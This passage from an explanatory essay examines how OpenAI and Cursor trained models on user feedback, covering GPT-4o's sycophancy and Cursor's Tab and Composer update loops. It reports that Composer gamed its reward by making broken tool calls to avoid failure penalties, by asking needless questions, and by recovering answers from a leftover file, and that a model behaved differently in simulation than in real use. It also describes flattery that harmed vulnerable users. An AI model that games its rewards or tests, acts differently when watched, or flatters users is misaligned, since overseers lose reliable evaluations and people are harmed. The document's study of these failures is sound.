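Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an earlier version, from late March, that was also sycophantic. Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too flattering. The company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

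In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Many users found the new model cold, and the backlash forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back (Roytburg, 2025). Four months earlier, public complaints about excessive flattery had led the company to withdraw one version of GPT-4o.

These complaints don't necessarily contradict each other. People can enjoy a warm chatbot and dislike obvious flattery, and different users may have complained each time. But it is hard to treat the complaints as corrections towards one fixed goal. In early 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders credited a recovery in ChatGPT's growth to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities and were better at workplace tasks. Because personality and workplace performance both changed, the growth doesn't show how much users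 valued the warmth.

In late 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman was still telling staff to make "better use of user signals", according to a memo described in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* describes the company's 2026 effort to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, another habit that seems designed to keep people talking. The article doesn't establish that training on user reactions caused the habit.

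In late 2026, Gubailovsky described in a Russian article for *TechInsider* a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. That tendency grew worse across models, and training on ratings is only one possible cause.

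### Code completion with a two-hour loop

Cursor trained its models much more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained the 2025 version on what users accepted.

In a simplified form of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

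0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and no others. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method, policy gradient, is exact only for actions chosen by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor released the new version to users and collected new reactions. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, the model handled roughly 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

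The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number accepted therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The improvement came mainly from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want.

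This is probably the clearest success for fast feedback from users. The action is small, and the programmer sees it immediately and can reject it with almost no effort. But Jackson and colleagues compare the new model with the old one, not a two-hour loop with a slower loop, so their figures don't show how much the speed contributed.

### A coding agent with a five-hour loop

Cursor's Composer does longer tasks. It's an agent, a program that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle had these steps:

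1. The editor recorded how users responded to the current version.
2. Cursor converted billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updated the model.
3. The new version took a set of automatic tests, to check that it hadn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results were good, Cursor released it to users, and the next cycle began.

One reason to train on real use is that simulated users are inaccurate. Another comes from an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, where Federico Cassano of Cursor said that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two. Results in simulation may therefore be better than what users will see.

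An A/B test of Composer 1.5 found modest improvements. The share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The company doesn't give the number of users or the margin of error. Jackson and colleagues argue that short cycles help because the model learns from its own recent behaviour, and that older data would raise the risk of over-optimisation. Their argument agrees with the language-model experiments on fresh responses, but the A/B test didn't compare cycle lengths.

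Training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved Composer's tool calls, such as commands for reading a file, which it sometimes gets wrong. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. For example, if success earns 1 and failure −1, an agent with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average by attempting the task, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and treating them as failures. Its account doesn't explain how staff discovered the problem.

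The other hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking once it had enough information. Staff monitoring its behaviour saw the share of responses with edits fall sharply and changed the reward function to stop the decline.

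Both hacks come from giving inaction a value of zero. Cursor wanted this for Tab, since a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but a person who has asked an agent to do a task gets no help if the agent does nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also more likely to be caught, because users who need working code will object. They say each hack therefore serves as a bug report. This is partly true, since real use exposed faults in the reward that a simulated test might have missed. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in these cases it didn't. The five-hour loop reinforced the needless questions until someone looked at a chart and rewrote the reward.

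Fast cycles also leave less time for this kind of inspection. OpenAI's staff needed about two days of public use to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o. A model updated every five hours could go through nine further updates in that time. The automatic tests before each release can catch problems at that speed, but only those that someone has thought to test for.

### When a task takes longer than the loop

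In early 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected feedback to become rarer as agents took on longer tasks and users checked on them only every few hours or less often. They also expected it to become clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Longer tasks also limit how short the feedback loop can be. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new model every five hours, at least one newer model will have replaced the one that began the task by the time the user judges the result. Cursor could release updates less often or learn from slightly outdated behaviour. Faster training computers would not remove this delay, because much of it would be the time the task takes.

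A single verdict on a long task also gives little information about which step was wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. To correct it, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities at that step without the hint, in addition to using the reward for the whole task.

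This method can reduce the number of verdicts needed, but a person or program still has to recognise the mistake and supply a suitable hint. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a program, the model has to rebuild it, and automatic tests provide the reward. These tests are fast and don't depend on a user coming back. But a model can also exploit flaws in the tests, and monitoring tools detected the model recovering a deleted function's description from a leftover file instead of working it out.

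### Harms that users don't report

Users can correct a fault only if they notice it and react to it. With flattery, the people most affected may be the least likely to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, so the cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. But people in serious trouble kept using the product, and every return visit would have counted in its favour in a test that measured daily use.

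In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received early signs of the problem in emails from people who believed that ChatGPT had understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The senders were enthusiastic, so ratings would have shown them as satisfied customers. The company's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations and weren't yet searching conversations for psychological distress. OpenAI took five days to withdraw a model whose flattery annoyed its most vocal users, but about five months passed between the first emails and the release of a default model that pushed back against delusions.

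Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if all 70 stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users who returned would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, which an ordinary improvement elsewhere could easily outweigh.

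Heavy use is an equally uncertain sign of benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use it more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful. But a company that rewards a model for bringing people back can't tell from usage alone whether the model is helping them or making them dependent.

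A less dramatic version of the same problem occurs in code. Cursor counts an edit as more successful if it stays in the user's code. An edit with a security flaw that nobody notices also stays there, perhaps for years, and the model will have gone through hundreds of updates before anyone finds the flaw.
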